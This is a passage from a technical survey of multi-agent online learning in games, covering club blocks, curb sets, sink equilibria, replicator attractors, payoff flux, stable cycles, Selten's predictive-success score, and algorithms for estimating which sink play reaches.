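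Assuming steepness excludes the projection dynamic. Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, removed this assumption for continuous time without noise. They use the difference between the highest value of Σ y(a) x(a) − h(x) that a player can reach using all actions and the highest value using only actions in the block. With the entropy penalty, this difference is −log(1 − q) for a player who puts probability q outside the block. The difference is zero exactly on the span, and near a club block its sum over the players falls at a rate at least proportional to the outside probability. The same argument works for steep and non-steep penalties.

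Abbadi and colleagues need one of two further assumptions to prove the converse, that every stable and attracting span belongs to a club block. The first is that no player is ever indifferent between two actions when the others play pure strategies. The second is that the penalty is steep, some regularity conditions hold, and attraction also holds from starts where some actions have zero probability.

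In Basu and Weibull's two-row game, Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom when Column plays Left, because both give Row a payoff of 1. If Column always plays Left, the replicator dynamic never changes Row's probabilities, so play that starts near (Top, Left) may stay near it without converging to it.

Both repairs apply only to continuous time, so the gap remains for the discrete-time algorithms that people run. The 2023 result still gives convergence from an open set of starting scores, including with the Euclidean penalty.

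All these results are local, since they describe play that starts near a block. Boone and Mertikopoulos also proved a result that holds from any starting point if the step sizes shrink fast enough relative to the noise. For any deviation by one player, the limit set (all the points that play keeps approaching) must contain a point where the deviation would not increase that player's payoff. This requirement is weak, because the point can differ from one deviation to another. For example, the span of the block in which both players use only the dominated actions B and D satisfies it in the previous section's game.

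### How fast play approaches a block

The rates follow from the condition that defines the choice map, under which y(a) − θ′(x(a)) is equal for all actions in use. If an inside action leads an outside action by L, then

θ′(x_out) = θ′(x_in) − L

as long as both remain in use. For the entropy penalty, this gives x_out = x_in · exp(−L), which is at most exp(−L). For the square-root penalty, x_out is at most 4/L². For the Euclidean penalty, x_out = x_in − L, so the outside action has disappeared by the time the lead reaches 1.

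Near a club block, the lead grows at least in proportion to the total step size so far, apart from errors. Boone and Mertikopoulos use this to derive bounds that hold with high probability when the starting scores are suitable. The table shows how the bound on the distance to the span shrinks with the number of rounds n, where c is a positive constant that depends on the game and the algorithm.

| Penalty | Constant step size | Step size proportional to 1/n |
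|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Zero after finitely many rounds | Zero after finitely many rounds |
| Entropy | Geometrically, like exp(−cn) | Like n to the power −c |
| Square root | Like 1/n² | Like 1/(log n)² |

The right-hand column is much slower because step sizes of 1/n add up to only about log n after n rounds. Even for the Euclidean penalty, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the total step size required. Choosing the entropy penalty alone therefore does not ensure fast convergence.

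For players who observe only their own payoffs, the bound applies to their strategy before they mix in random play. They still occasionally try actions outside the set, but less and less often.

With persistent noise, the lead in Cauvin and colleagues' model grows in proportion to time t, while accumulated noise is at most of order √(t log log t). The lead eventually becomes much larger than the noise, but this can take a long time if the noise is strong or the payoff margin is small. None of these rates includes the time play takes to come near a block.

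### Club blocks and curb sets

Every club block is a curb set. An action outside the block gives a player a lower payoff than every action inside it, against each combination of the other players' inside actions. The same is true in expectation under any belief over those combinations, so an outside action is never a best reply to such a belief.

The converse fails, because an action outside the block may do better than a poor one inside it without ever being the best choice. Suppose Row's action 4 paid −1/2 instead of −2 against Column's actions 1 to 3. The best of Row's actions 1 to 3 still has an expected payoff of at least 0 against any belief over the block, so the block remains a minimal curb set. But at (2,1) Row earns −1 and would earn −1/2 by switching to 4, so the block is no longer a club set. The smallest club set containing it is now the whole game.

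This matters for regularized learners, because play under the replicator dynamic can start arbitrarily close to the nine-profile block and still end at (4,4). Suppose Row starts with nearly all probability on action 2 and most of the rest on action 4, Column starts with nearly all probability on action 1, and every other probability is extremely small. Row first moves from 2 to 4, because action 4 earns more than action 2 and the even better actions 1 and 3 are still too rare to matter. Column's action 4 then earns 2 while its other actions earn −2, so Column moves to action 4 before Row's action 1 can recover.

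Hurkens's players would stay in the block once they remembered only actions inside it. The appropriate closure condition therefore depends on the learning rule. Curb sets suit learners who choose best replies, but regularized learners also reinforce actions that are merely better than their current average, so they need the stricter condition of closure under better replies.

Club blocks are easier to find than curb sets because the search only compares entries in the payoff table, whereas the search for curb sets requires linear programs. We can start from a single profile and add to each player's set every action whose payoff is at least as high as that of some action already in it, against some combination of actions in the other players' sets. Repeating this until there are no more actions to add gives the smallest club block that contains the starting profile.

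Under their assumptions, Boone and Mertikopoulos also link minimal club blocks to spans that are stable and attracting and contain no smaller such set. Drawing on Ritzberger and Weibull, they add that each minimal club block contains a connected group of Nash equilibria such that any game with slightly different payoffs has an equilibrium near the group.

They also write, incorrectly, that minimal club blocks contain no dominated actions. Suppose Row in the original four-by-four game has an extra action, 1′, which always pays Row 0.1 less than action 1 and gives Column the same payoffs. Action 1 strictly dominates 1′, but 1′ pays 0.9 against Column's action 1, while action 2 pays −1, so any club block that contains actions 1 to 3 must also contain 1′. The resulting block of twelve profiles is a minimal club block with a dominated action.

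In continuous time without noise, the score of 1′ falls behind that of action 1 by 0.1 per unit of time, so the probability of 1′ eventually vanishes. The club block still has to include 1′ because a player who starts near action 2 may use it heavily for a while. The span therefore covers temporary as well as long-run behaviour.

### Motion inside the block

The equivalence theorem does not determine how play moves once it is near the span of a club block. In the nine-profile block, play could in principle stay at the mixed equilibrium, follow the cycle of best replies or move less regularly. All of these are consistent with convergence to the span.

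Regularized learning produces several kinds of motion. Matching Pennies is a zero-sum game in which one player wants two coins to show the same side and the other wants them to differ. In this game, the replicator dynamic circles the equilibrium at a constant distance, in a suitable measure. More generally, in two-player zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, almost all FTRL trajectories return infinitely often to points arbitrarily close to their start. Boone and Mertikopoulos cite work showing that regularized learning can be chaotic in some games, which makes the path unpredictable in practice even when the rule and the payoffs are known.

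Cauvin and colleagues proved that if noise affects the scores in every direction, then under mild conditions on the penalty, each player comes arbitrarily close to some pure strategy again and again. They also showed that play can converge only to a pure Nash equilibrium. The nine-profile block contains none, so the play of noisy learners who remain near it never converges. In Matching Pennies, noise makes play drift away from the mixed equilibrium on average.

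The only club block in Matching Pennies is the whole game, so the theorem excludes nothing there. In the four-by-four game, it rules out lasting use of action 4 by players who start close enough to the block, but each player's average payoff could still be anywhere between −1 and 1. The six profiles in the cycle of best replies would give a narrower forecast. No better reply leads out of them either, but they do not form a block, so the equivalence theorem does not cover them.

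## Preference graphs, sink equilibria and attractors

Theorists study closed sets of any shape, such as the six-profile cycle of best replies, by drawing the game's preference graph. The graph has one node for each pure profile, and an arrow runs from one profile to another if a single player can make the change and earns at least as much afterwards. If the player earns the same, arrows run both ways.

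### The graph of the four-by-four game

| Profile | Payoffs | Arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1, 0 | (1,2) |
| (1,2) | 0, 1 | (2,2) |
| (2,2) | 1, 0 | (2,3) |
| (2,3) | 0, 1 | (3,3) |
| (3,3) | 1, 0 | (3,1) |
| (3,1) | 0, 1 | (1,1) |
| (1,3) | −1, −1 | (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,3) |
| (2,1) | −1, −1 | (1,1), (3,1), (2,2), (2,3) |
| (3,2) | −1, −1 | (1,2), (2,2), (3,1), (3,3) |
| (4,4) | 2, 2 | none |

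The remaining six profiles, in which exactly one player uses action 4, have arrows both to (4,4) and into the block. No profile in the table has an arrow to any of these six.

A sink equilibrium, or sink, is a group of profiles that can all reach one another along arrows and that no arrow leaves. This game has two sinks, (4,4) and the six-profile cycle. Sinks are the same as minimal club sets, and every finite game has at least one. If players move one at a time, and both the player who moves and the better reply they take are chosen at random, play eventually enters a sink with probability one.

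The cycle is a more precise prediction than the block. Its span consists of six edges. On each edge, one player uses a single action and the other mixes two, so each player earns between 0 and 1 and their payoffs sum to 1. The payoffs sum to 0 at the mixed equilibrium inside the block and to −2 at each of the three excluded profiles.

Dropping the requirement that the set be a block can also preserve a prediction. Suppose again that Row's payoff from action 4 against Column's actions 1 to 3 is −1/2 instead of −2, so that the block is no longer closed under better replies. Row's payoff on the cycle is never below 0, so Row would not gain by switching to action 4, and the cycle is still a sink.

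The sharper prediction is wrong for Hurkens's players, who keep returning to the three profiles outside the cycle, so the right set for them is the block.

### From best-reply graphs to attractors

Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced sink equilibria in 2005. At the time, computer scientists measured the harm from selfish behaviour by comparing equilibria with the best possible outcome. Biggar and Papadimitriou recount that Goemans and his co-authors found this measure unsuitable for play that never settles, and proposed a "price of sinking" based on sink equilibria instead.

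Their graph contained only best replies, which can change which outcomes form a sink. Suppose Row's action 4 paid 0.1 against Column's actions 1 to 3. At (1,2) Row earns 0 and the best reply is still action 2, so the cycle remains a sink of the best-reply graph. But action 4 now also improves on action 1, and once Row plays it, Column gains by playing 4 too. The preference graph therefore has an arrow out of the cycle, and its only sink is (4,4).

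In 2019, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proposed the sinks of the preference graph as proxies for the attractors of the replicator dynamic. In the same year, Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues used sinks to rank game-playing algorithms by strength. Oliver Biggar and Iman Shames then proved in 2023 that every replicator attractor contains at least one sink. The argument has three steps:

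1. Take the smallest block whose span meets the attractor. The replicator dynamic never introduces an unused action, so play on this span stays there, and the part of the attractor on it attracts play within it. This part contains only mixed profiles that use every action in the block, since otherwise a smaller block would do. But the dynamic preserves volume in the space of scores, so such a set cannot attract unless the block is a single pure profile. The attractor therefore contains a pure profile.
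2. Suppose an arrow leads from that profile to another one that pays the moving player more. Play that starts between the two, however close to the first, moves to the second. The attractor must therefore contain the second profile as well.
3. Repeating this step shows that the attractor contains every profile that arrows can reach, including a whole sink.

The replicator dynamic therefore has finitely many minimal attractors (attractors that contain no smaller attractor), which nobody had proved before.

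Abbadi and colleagues extended parts of this result to other learning rules. Under any FTRL rule, the pure profiles in a stable set are closed under strict better replies. If the penalty is steep and meets some regularity conditions, an attractor that contains a group of mutually reachable profiles contains the group's entire span. If all profiles in a game can reach one another, as in Matching Pennies, the only attractor is the whole space of mixed profiles.

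In several classes of games, the sinks identify the attractors exactly. When a sink is a block, the theorem for blocks applies. Abbadi and colleagues show that the minimal attractors of weakly acyclic games without ties are the strict equilibria. This may cover many large games, since they cite a result that, among games with a pure equilibrium and few actions per player, the share that is weakly acyclic approaches one exponentially fast as the number of players grows. Biggar and Shames proved that a two-player zero-sum game has a single sink, whose span is the only minimal attractor.

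### Local sources

These results suggested two conjectures about the replicator dynamic in general games. The exact conjecture was that the minimal attractors are precisely the spans of the sinks. The weaker matching conjecture was that each minimal attractor contains exactly one sink and every sink lies in a minimal attractor. Biggar and Papadimitriou refuted both in 2025.

The game below shows how the exact conjecture fails.

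| Row \ Column | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Middle** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only sink contains seven profiles, all except (Middle, Centre) and (Bottom, Right). Neither player gains by moving alone to either of those two, where both earn 0.

Now suppose play starts very close to (Top, Left), with Row occasionally playing Middle and Column occasionally playing Centre. Each switch pays a player 1 more as long as the other does not switch. If both switch with the same small probability w and never use their third action, the replicator dynamic gives

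dw/dt = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w).

So w rises towards 1/2, and the probability of (Middle, Centre) rises towards 1/4. Every point in the sink's span gives that profile probability zero. Play can therefore start arbitrarily close to the span, even with tiny probabilities on Bottom and Right, and still move a fixed distance away, so the span is not an attractor.

The excursion may be temporary. If the two switching probabilities differ slightly, play approaches the even mixture and then turns towards (Top, Centre) or (Middle, Left), both of which are in the sink. But play that starts near an attractor has to stay close to it at all times.

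(Top, Left) is an example of a local source. In general, a local source of a sink is a pure or mixed profile x in the sink's span for which there is a block such that:

- x uses only actions in the block;
- the block's span is not wholly inside the sink's span;
- within the block, each player is indifferent among the actions they use at x and would earn strictly more from any other action.

Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that the span of a sink with a local source is never a replicator attractor, so one such sink is enough to refute the exact conjecture.

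Refuting the matching conjecture requires a path from one sink to another. With three players this is fairly simple. Suppose each player chooses In or Out, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose In and 0 otherwise. From all-Out, any player gains by switching to In, but after that nobody can gain by switching, so no sequence of better replies leads from all-Out to all-In.

The replicator dynamic can nevertheless connect them. If all three players choose In with the same probability w, then

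dw/dt = w(1 − w)(1 − 2w)².

This is positive except at 0, 1/2 and 1. Play that starts near all-Out approaches the even mixture, and play that starts slightly beyond the even mixture goes on to all-In. An attractor that contains all-Out must therefore contain both the even mixture and all-In. Biggar and Papadimitriou place this game inside a larger one, whose three players have three, three and two actions, and in which all-Out and all-In belong to different sinks. These sinks cannot belong to separate minimal attractors, so the matching conjecture fails for three players, and adding more players does not change this.

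The same construction is impossible with two players. If no arrow leads into one profile and no arrow leads out of another, there is always a path from the first to the second, because one player can switch and then the other. Biggar and Papadimitriou therefore built a longer chain. It runs from a pure local source through three mixed rest points, each in a different two-by-two part of the game, and ends in another sink. Suitable payoffs make each rest point unstable in the direction of the next. This game also has two sinks but only one minimal attractor, which refutes the matching conjecture for two players.

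### Why payoff sizes matter

The preference graph records the direction of each gain but not its size. Abbadi and colleagues constructed a game with three players and two actions each in which the sizes decide the outcome under every FTRL rule. Player 1 chooses Front or Back, player 2 Left or Right, and player 3 Top or Bottom. The only club set smaller than the whole game contains all eight profiles except (Back, Left, Bottom). Its span consists of three faces of the cube of mixed profiles.

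When player 3 plays Top, players 1 and 2 face a version of Matching Pennies in which mixing evenly is an equilibrium. Player 3 gets 1 from Top if player 1 plays Back, and 10 from Bottom if the others play Front and Left. Otherwise player 3 gets 0. If the others mix evenly, player 3's expected payoff is 1/2 from Top and 5/2 from Bottom.

Suppose players 1 and 2 mix evenly and player 3 plays Bottom with a very small probability. Player 3 then moves towards Bottom. The proof that play leaves the span must rule out players 1 and 2 first drifting to another face of the span. It uses a measure of their distance from even mixing, which stays constant while player 3 plays Top and can change only in proportion to the probability of Bottom. That probability grows quickly enough to limit the total drift, so the excluded profile reaches a fixed positive probability, however small the initial probability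 of Bottom.

Unlike the earlier counterexamples, this escape does not depend on the replicator dynamic. It starts from profiles in which every action has positive probability, and it also occurs under rules such as the projection dynamic. The smallest attractor containing the club set is not the span of any set of pure profiles.

Abbadi and colleagues also present four games that have the same preference graph and differ in a single payoff. None has an attractor smaller than the whole space, but trajectories converge to different faces in different games and become more complicated from one game to the next. The researchers note that this matters to designers who must choose numerical rewards to represent a ranking of outcomes, as in preference learning, because two sets of rewards with the same ranking can lead the learners to very different long-run behaviour.

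### Payoff flux and resilience

To restore the link between sinks and attractors, Abbadi and colleagues add up the players' gains and losses. For two pure profiles β and α, the payoff flux from β to α is

Φ(β, α) = Σ over players i of [uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(β)].

The term uᵢ(αᵢ, β₋ᵢ) is player i's payoff when i alone switches to their action in α and everyone else stays at β. For example, from (1,1) to (3,2) in the four-by-four game, Row loses 1 by switching to action 3 and Column gains 1 by switching to action 2, so the flux is 0. The table gives the flux from each profile in the cycle to the other three profiles of the block.

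| From \ To | (1,3) | (2,1) | (3,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(1,1)** | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| **(1,2)** | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| **(2,2)** | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| **(2,3)** | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| **(3,3)** | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| **(3,1)** | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The flux from the cycle to the seven profiles that include action 4 lies between −5 and −2.

A set is resilient to aggregate deviations if the flux from every profile inside it to every profile outside it is at most zero. It is strictly resilient if every such flux is negative. The cycle is resilient but not strictly resilient. It is also a club set, so by a theorem of Abbadi and colleagues its span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic.

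The proof uses a simple property of that dynamic. If x(α) is the probability that the players' mixed strategies give to profile α, then

dx(α)/dt = x(α) Φ(x, α),

where Φ(x, α) is the average flux to α from profiles drawn according to current play. Near the span of a resilient set, most of this average comes from profiles inside the set, so it is negative or close to zero. The proof shows that the total probability outside the set shrinks.

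This holds despite the zeros in the table. Near (1,1), the only outside profile in the block with zero flux is (3,2), which requires both players to deviate. When they do, they also put some probability on (1,2) and (3,1), from which the flux to (3,2) is −1 and −2 respectively. Play at (1,3) or (2,1) could still increase the probability of (3,2), but those two profiles are each one deviation away from (1,1), and their own probabilities fall much faster than any such increase.

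Strict resilience gives a broader result, because the span of a strictly resilient set is an attractor under every FTRL rule whose penalty is steep and meets the regularity conditions. The theorem cannot apply to the cycle, even if we change the payoffs while keeping their order. An arrow's weight is the moving player's gain, and each zero in the table is the weight of the arrow leaving a profile minus the weight of the arrow arriving there. These six differences always sum to zero around the cycle, so they can't all be negative. They can all be at most zero only if every arrow in the cycle has the same weight.

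Resilience is sufficient for stability but not necessary. For example, the nine-profile block is not resilient, because Row loses 1 and Column gains 2 from (2,1) to (4,3), which makes the flux +1. Its span is still an attractor by the theorem for blocks.

#### Pseudoconvex sinks

For two players, Biggar and Papadimitriou found a less demanding condition. If a sink is pseudoconvex, its span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. They call a two-by-two part of the game a cavity if exactly three of its four profiles belong to the sink, and they call a sink without cavities a block. A sink is pseudoconvex if, in every cavity, the flux to the profile outside the sink from the diagonally opposite profile is never positive.

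A cavity passes if both players lose by leaving the opposite profile, or if one gains and the other loses at least as much. If both gain, the opposite profile is a local source and the cavity fails. The three-by-three game fails in this way, because the flux from (Top, Left) to (Middle, Centre) is +2. The cycle in the four-by-four game passes. Its six cavities correspond to the six zeros in the table.

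The condition also helps explain why zero-sum games are so well-behaved. In a two-player zero-sum game, Φ(α, β) = −Φ(β, α), because one player's payoffs cancel the other's. The outside profile of a cavity has arrows to both of its neighbours in the sink, so the flux from it to the opposite profile is positive. The flux in the other direction is therefore negative, which makes every sink pseudoconvex.

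The same cancellation shows that there is only one sink. Suppose (a, b) belonged to one sink and (c, d) to another. These two profiles can't share an action, since an arrow would then join the two sinks. The profiles (a, d) and (c, b) can't belong to either sink for the same reason, so each has arrows to both (a, b) and (c, d). The flux between (a, d) and (c, b) would then be positive in both directions, which is impossible.

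### Sinks that are cycles

Pseudoconvexity and resilience both depend on payoff sizes, but Shapley's original result does not. Suppose Column's payoff at (1,2) rises from 1 to 3. The flux from (1,1) to (3,2) becomes +2, so the cycle is no longer pseudoconvex or resilient. But the arrows don't change, and fictitious play still follows the cycle.

In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that if a sink consists of a single cycle, its span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, regardless of the payoff sizes or the number of players.

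The theorem also covers the three-player mismatching game that James Jordan introduced in 1993 and that Hart and Mas-Colell used in their proof. At the two profiles where everyone makes the same choice, all three players want to switch. At each of the other six, exactly one player does, so these six form a cyclic sink. Earlier proofs for Jordan's game usually relied on symmetry or special payoffs. In 2011, Robert Kleinberg and colleagues showed that in a family of such games, payoffs on the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

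#### A test for stable cycles

A cycle can attract play even if it is not a sink. Biggar and Papadimitriou therefore give a test for any repeating sequence of profiles. It follows the running totals of all the players' actions under continuous-time fictitious play:

1. While play stays at one profile, each total changes at a constant rate. The next switch occurs when another action catches up with the leading one, so the waiting time is their gap divided by the weight of the corresponding arrow.
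2. The totals at the switch are therefore a linear function of the totals at the start, and a matrix can represent that function.
3. Multiplying the matrices for all the arrows in the sequence gives a single matrix for one full lap.
4. The sequence is stable if this matrix has a real eigenvalue larger in size than all the others and if totals in the direction of its eigenvector produce the switches in the right order, with a positive wait before each. The eigenvalue is then greater than 1.

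In the four-by-four game's cycle, each run is eventually about 2.55 times as long as the one before it, so the largest eigenvalue is about 2.55⁶, or 273. Each lap therefore takes about 273 times as long as the previous one.

The test also applies to the replicator dynamic. Once the running totals are far apart, a player with the entropy penalty puts almost all probability on the leading action, as in fictitious play. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the difference between the two dynamics over a lap vanishes as the totals grow, and that the same sequences are stable under both.

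In the earlier game where Row's action 4 pays 0.1 against Column's actions 1 to 3, the preference graph has an arrow out of the cycle at (1,2). Along the cycle, Row alternates between runs that pay 1 and longer runs that pay 0. Once the run lengths grow steadily, the total payoff of Row's leading action never falls below about 28% of the elapsed time. Action 4's total is only 10% of the elapsed time, so fictitious play never chooses it and the cycle passes the test.

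In this game, an open set of starting points leads to the cycle, although the only sink is (4,4). The cycle isn't an attractor, because some nearby starting points lead elsewhere. Near (1,2), Row plays mostly action 1. If Row's probability of playing action 4 is far higher than that of action 2, Row can move to 4 before the probability of action 2 grows enough, and Column then follows. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, most stable cycles are like this one. A forecaster who lists only the sinks can therefore miss patterns that persist from many starting points.

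Cycles of four profiles are a special case. They involve only two players and two actions for each, as in Matching Pennies, and every lap takes as long as the previous one. Fictitious play can follow such a cycle forever only if the cycle spans the support of a Nash equilibrium, and average play then converges to that equilibrium. According to Ulrich Berger's analysis of two-player games in which one player has only two actions, fictitious play almost always ends at a pure equilibrium or in a four-profile cycle. This helps explain why average play so often converges in small games.

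Longer cycles may allow a more precise forecast than the set itself. Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins studied a version of fictitious play that gives recent rounds more weight. In games with a suitable cycle, the players' beliefs then converge to a single point, the time average of the cycle. This point generally differs from the Nash equilibrium, and several laboratory experiments have compared the two predictions.

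### The cost of computing the sets

Sinks are cheap to find if the payoff table is available. The other tasks vary.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Find all sinks | Almost linear in the size of the payoff table |
| Check whether a two-player sink is pseudoconvex | One check for each cavity |
| Check whether a given set is resilient | Players × profiles inside × profiles outside |
| Find a resilient set | Players × (number of profiles)² |
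| Test a given cycle for stability | Polynomial in the number of actions and the length of the cycle |
| Find a stable cycle | No polynomial method known |

To find resilient sets, Abbadi and colleagues draw a second graph, with an arrow from β to α whenever Φ(β, α) is positive. A set that no arrow leaves is resilient. For two players with a thousand actions each, this method takes on the order of two trillion steps. Finding the sinks of the preference graph is much faster, because the payoff table has only two million entries. Both are easier than solving the billions of linear programs in the bound for finding all minimal curb sets, or than computing a mixed equilibrium in the worst case.

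A game's payoff table grows exponentially with the number of players, so analysts usually describe games with many players by a short rule for computing payoffs. Alex Fabrikant and Papadimitriou showed in 2008 that for many descriptions of this kind, even basic questions about sinks are PSPACE-complete. These questions are therefore at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input.

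### What remains unproved

If a sink has a local source, its span is unstable under the replicator dynamic. Biggar and Papadimitriou conjecture that every unstable sink has one, but this is still open. The three-player game of Abbadi and colleagues is consistent with the conjecture, because the midpoint of the Top face, where players 1 and 2 mix evenly, is a mixed local source. But the game has no pure local source, so checking only pure profiles could make an unstable sink look stable.

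Even a proof would not give a practical test, because mixed local sources may be hard to find. Nobody has an efficient way to decide whether a sink's span is an attractor, or a procedure for adding the missing points when it is not. Biggar and Papadimitriou hope for a polynomial-time algorithm that takes any two-player game and returns its attractors. Abbadi and colleagues ask whether a condition on the payoffs at pure profiles could be both necessary and sufficient for stability.

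The results also differ in which learning rules they cover. Pseudoconvexity and the cycle theorem apply to the replicator dynamic, and it is not known whether the cycle theorem holds for FTRL in general. In the four-by-four game, every FTRL rule in continuous time without noise makes the span of the nine-profile block stable and attracting, but the proof for the six-profile cycle does not extend to rules such as the projection dynamic.

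Attractors may be too strict a standard. Biggar and Papadimitriou describe a game with two actions for Row and three for Column, in which Column's second action dominates the third. All six profiles can reach one another, so the only attractor is the whole space. Yet whenever every action starts with positive probability, the third action eventually vanishes and play converges to the remaining two-by-two block. If play starts close enough to an unfavourable profile, the dominated action first becomes common, and the delay before it vanishes has no upper limit. A weaker definition of convergence would allow the smaller block as the prediction, but theorists have not yet found a definition that gives such predictions for games in general.

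## Which set play reaches and how much a set rules out

A set-valued prediction is useful if play ends up in the set and the set excludes much of what could have happened. These requirements conflict because enlarging a set can make it correct more often but also makes it rule out less.

### Scoring a set

Reinhard Selten proposed a way to weigh the two in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (1991). His score is the hit rate (the share of observations that fall in the predicted set) minus the area (the share of all possible outcomes that the set contains). Predicting every possible outcome scores 1 − 1 = 0. If outcomes were spread evenly at random, any set's hit rate would on average equal its area, so its average score would also be 0.

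Suppose every observation of the four-by-four game falls in the predicted set.

| Prediction | Profiles allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalizable profiles | 16 of 16 | 0 |
| Both minimal curb sets | 10 of 16 | 3/8 |
| Both sink equilibria | 7 of 16 | 9/16 |

The sinks score higher because they leave out the block's three profiles in which both players earn −1. When the curb sets hit every observation, the sinks keep this advantage only if they hit more than 13/16, or 81%, of them. If play were spread evenly over the block, the sinks would hit two thirds of the time and score about 0.23, below the curb sets' 0.375. The sinks should therefore do better for players who move one at a time, while the curb sets may be the better choice for Hurkens's players, who use the whole block.

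Subtracting the area from the hit rate works better here than dividing by it. A forecast of (4,4) alone that was right in 10% of cases would have a ratio of 0.1/(1/16) = 1.6, the same as the two curb sets with a perfect record. Subtracting gives about 0.04 for (4,4) alone and 0.375 for the curb sets.

Counting pure profiles is a crude way to measure area. If each player gets a useless fifth action that always has a payoff of −10, the game has 25 profiles and the three scores rise to 9/25, 3/5 and 18/25, although we have learned nothing new about the original 16. Excluding a profile in which both players lose 2 also raises the score by as much as excluding a harmless one, and the score doesn't reflect how often or in what order the remaining profiles occur.

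For this reason the measure undervalues the regret conditions. These conditions limit miscoordination to about half of all rounds, but they score 0 here because some correlated equilibrium uses all sixteen profiles. Predictions about mixed strategies raise the opposite problem. The four-by-four game has a six-dimensional space of mixed profiles, and the spans of the block and of the cycle both have zero volume in it, so measuring by volume cannot distinguish them.

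### When a set rules out nothing

If every profile of a game can reach every other profile in the preference graph, the result of Abbadi and colleagues implies that no attractor is smaller than the whole space. Predictions based on sinks or attractors then rule nothing out and score 0.

According to *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025), the preference graph has this property in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions. Rock-paper-scissors is an example. If that equilibrium is the only one, curb sets rule nothing out either, because each of them must contain all the actions that some equilibrium uses.

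If a two-player zero-sum game has a strongly connected graph, a forecaster can still use the equilibrium, because it describes the average play of no-regret learners. Outside zero-sum games, a strongly connected graph can leave the forecaster with only the weaker limits that regret conditions place on the record of play.

### From starting points to outcomes

When a game has several sinks, listing them all may be too cautious. Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game*, propose assigning each one a probability. A sink's basin is the set of starting points from which play reaches that sink. Given a prior distribution over starting points, the sink's probability is the probability that play starts in its basin.

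Papadimitriou and Piliouras also prove that a noisy version of the exponential-weights rule almost surely ends up in a sink. In this version, players occasionally try unused actions, since otherwise every pure profile would be a resting point. The proof uses Gaussian noise, which can produce jumps of any size. They would like to replace it with bounded noise so that the result depends less on rare events.

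#### Pure starting points

*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) turned the proposal into an algorithm for priors that put all their weight on pure profiles. It models play as a random walk that follows each arrow of the preference graph with probability proportional to the moving player's gain.

In the four-by-four game, suppose play starts at (1,4), where both players earn −2. Row can gain 4 by switching to action 4. Column can gain 2, 3 or 1 by switching to actions 1, 2 or 3, and each of these switches leads into the block. The walk therefore goes to (4,4) with probability 4/10 and otherwise ends in the six-profile cycle. The probabilities are the same at the other five profiles with exactly one action 4. Play that starts in the block always ends in the cycle.

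If all sixteen profiles are equally likely starting points, the probability of ending at (4,4) is (1 + 6 · 0.4)/16, or about 21%. Other reasonable ways of choosing the next move give different probabilities.

| How play chooses the next move | (4,4) from a profile with exactly one 4 | (4,4) from a random pure profile |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the gain | 40% | 21% |
| Evenly among all strict better replies | 25% | 16% |
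| A random player moves to their best reply | 50% | 25% |

The prior matters at least as much. Under the proportional rule, the probability of (4,4) rises from 21% to 45% if each player independently starts with action 4 half the time instead of a quarter of the time.

Ties make the general calculation harder. Hakim and colleagues give tie arrows a vanishingly small probability ε, on the grounds that a player who drifts between two equally good actions needs a very long time to cross from one to the other. Solving the equations with ε as a symbol would be far too slow for large games, so their algorithm removes the ties step by step:

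1. Merge each sink into a single end point.
2. Ignoring ties, group the remaining profiles that can reach one another.
3. Find each group that play can leave only through a tie. Play stays there long enough to settle into a steady pattern, so the chance of each exit depends on how much time play spends next to it. Merge the group into one point and give it ordinary arrows with these probabilities.
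4. Regroup and repeat until no such group remains.
5. Delete the other ties, since play will almost surely reach a sink before it uses one.
6. Solve the linear equations that make each profile's probability of reaching a sink the weighted average of the probabilities at the next profiles.

In Basu and Weibull's three-row game, (Middle, Right) forms a group of the kind described in step 3. Play can leave it only if Column switches to Left, which does not change Column's payoff. Row then gains by moving to Top. The algorithm therefore assigns probability 1 to (Top, Left), although (Middle, Right) is a perfect equilibrium.

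Hakim and colleagues describe the running time as near-linear in their abstract, but their theorem gives a bound proportional to the number of arrows raised to the power 4/3. For two players with a thousand actions each, the graph has about a billion arrows, so the bound is around a trillion steps.

#### Mixed starting points

No comparable method exists for priors over mixed profiles. Suppose both players' mixed strategies in the four-by-four game are uniformly distributed. A player's probability of action 4 then exceeds t with probability (1 − t)³. Under the replicator dynamic, play approaches the block if both players' initial probabilities of action 4 are below 1/5, which has a 24% chance. It goes to (4,4) if both are above 3/7, which has a 3.5% chance. These simple bounds, calculated by hand, leave more than 70% of the starting points undecided.

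Hakim and colleagues therefore estimate the probabilities by simulation. They draw a starting point, run a noisy dynamic from it many times (40 in one example), record where the runs end, and repeat with new starting points. They tested this on a laptop, using random games in which the numbers of players and actions varied between 2 and 12. They stopped when the running average of outcomes was within 1% of the final average in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

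This criterion shows only that the estimate has stopped changing, and the estimate could still be wrong. To estimate a probability near 21% with a standard error of one percentage point, a forecaster needs about 1,700 independent runs with independently drawn starting points.

The noise in these simulations also affects the result. At each step, the players move towards a best reply among the actions they still use, and then chance shifts their probabilities. An action whose probability reaches zero is never used again. In the four-by-four game, if either player loses action 4 this way, play can never reach (4,4), however favourable the start was. Hakim and colleagues leave open how best to balance step size against noise strength.

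### Long-run shares instead of basins

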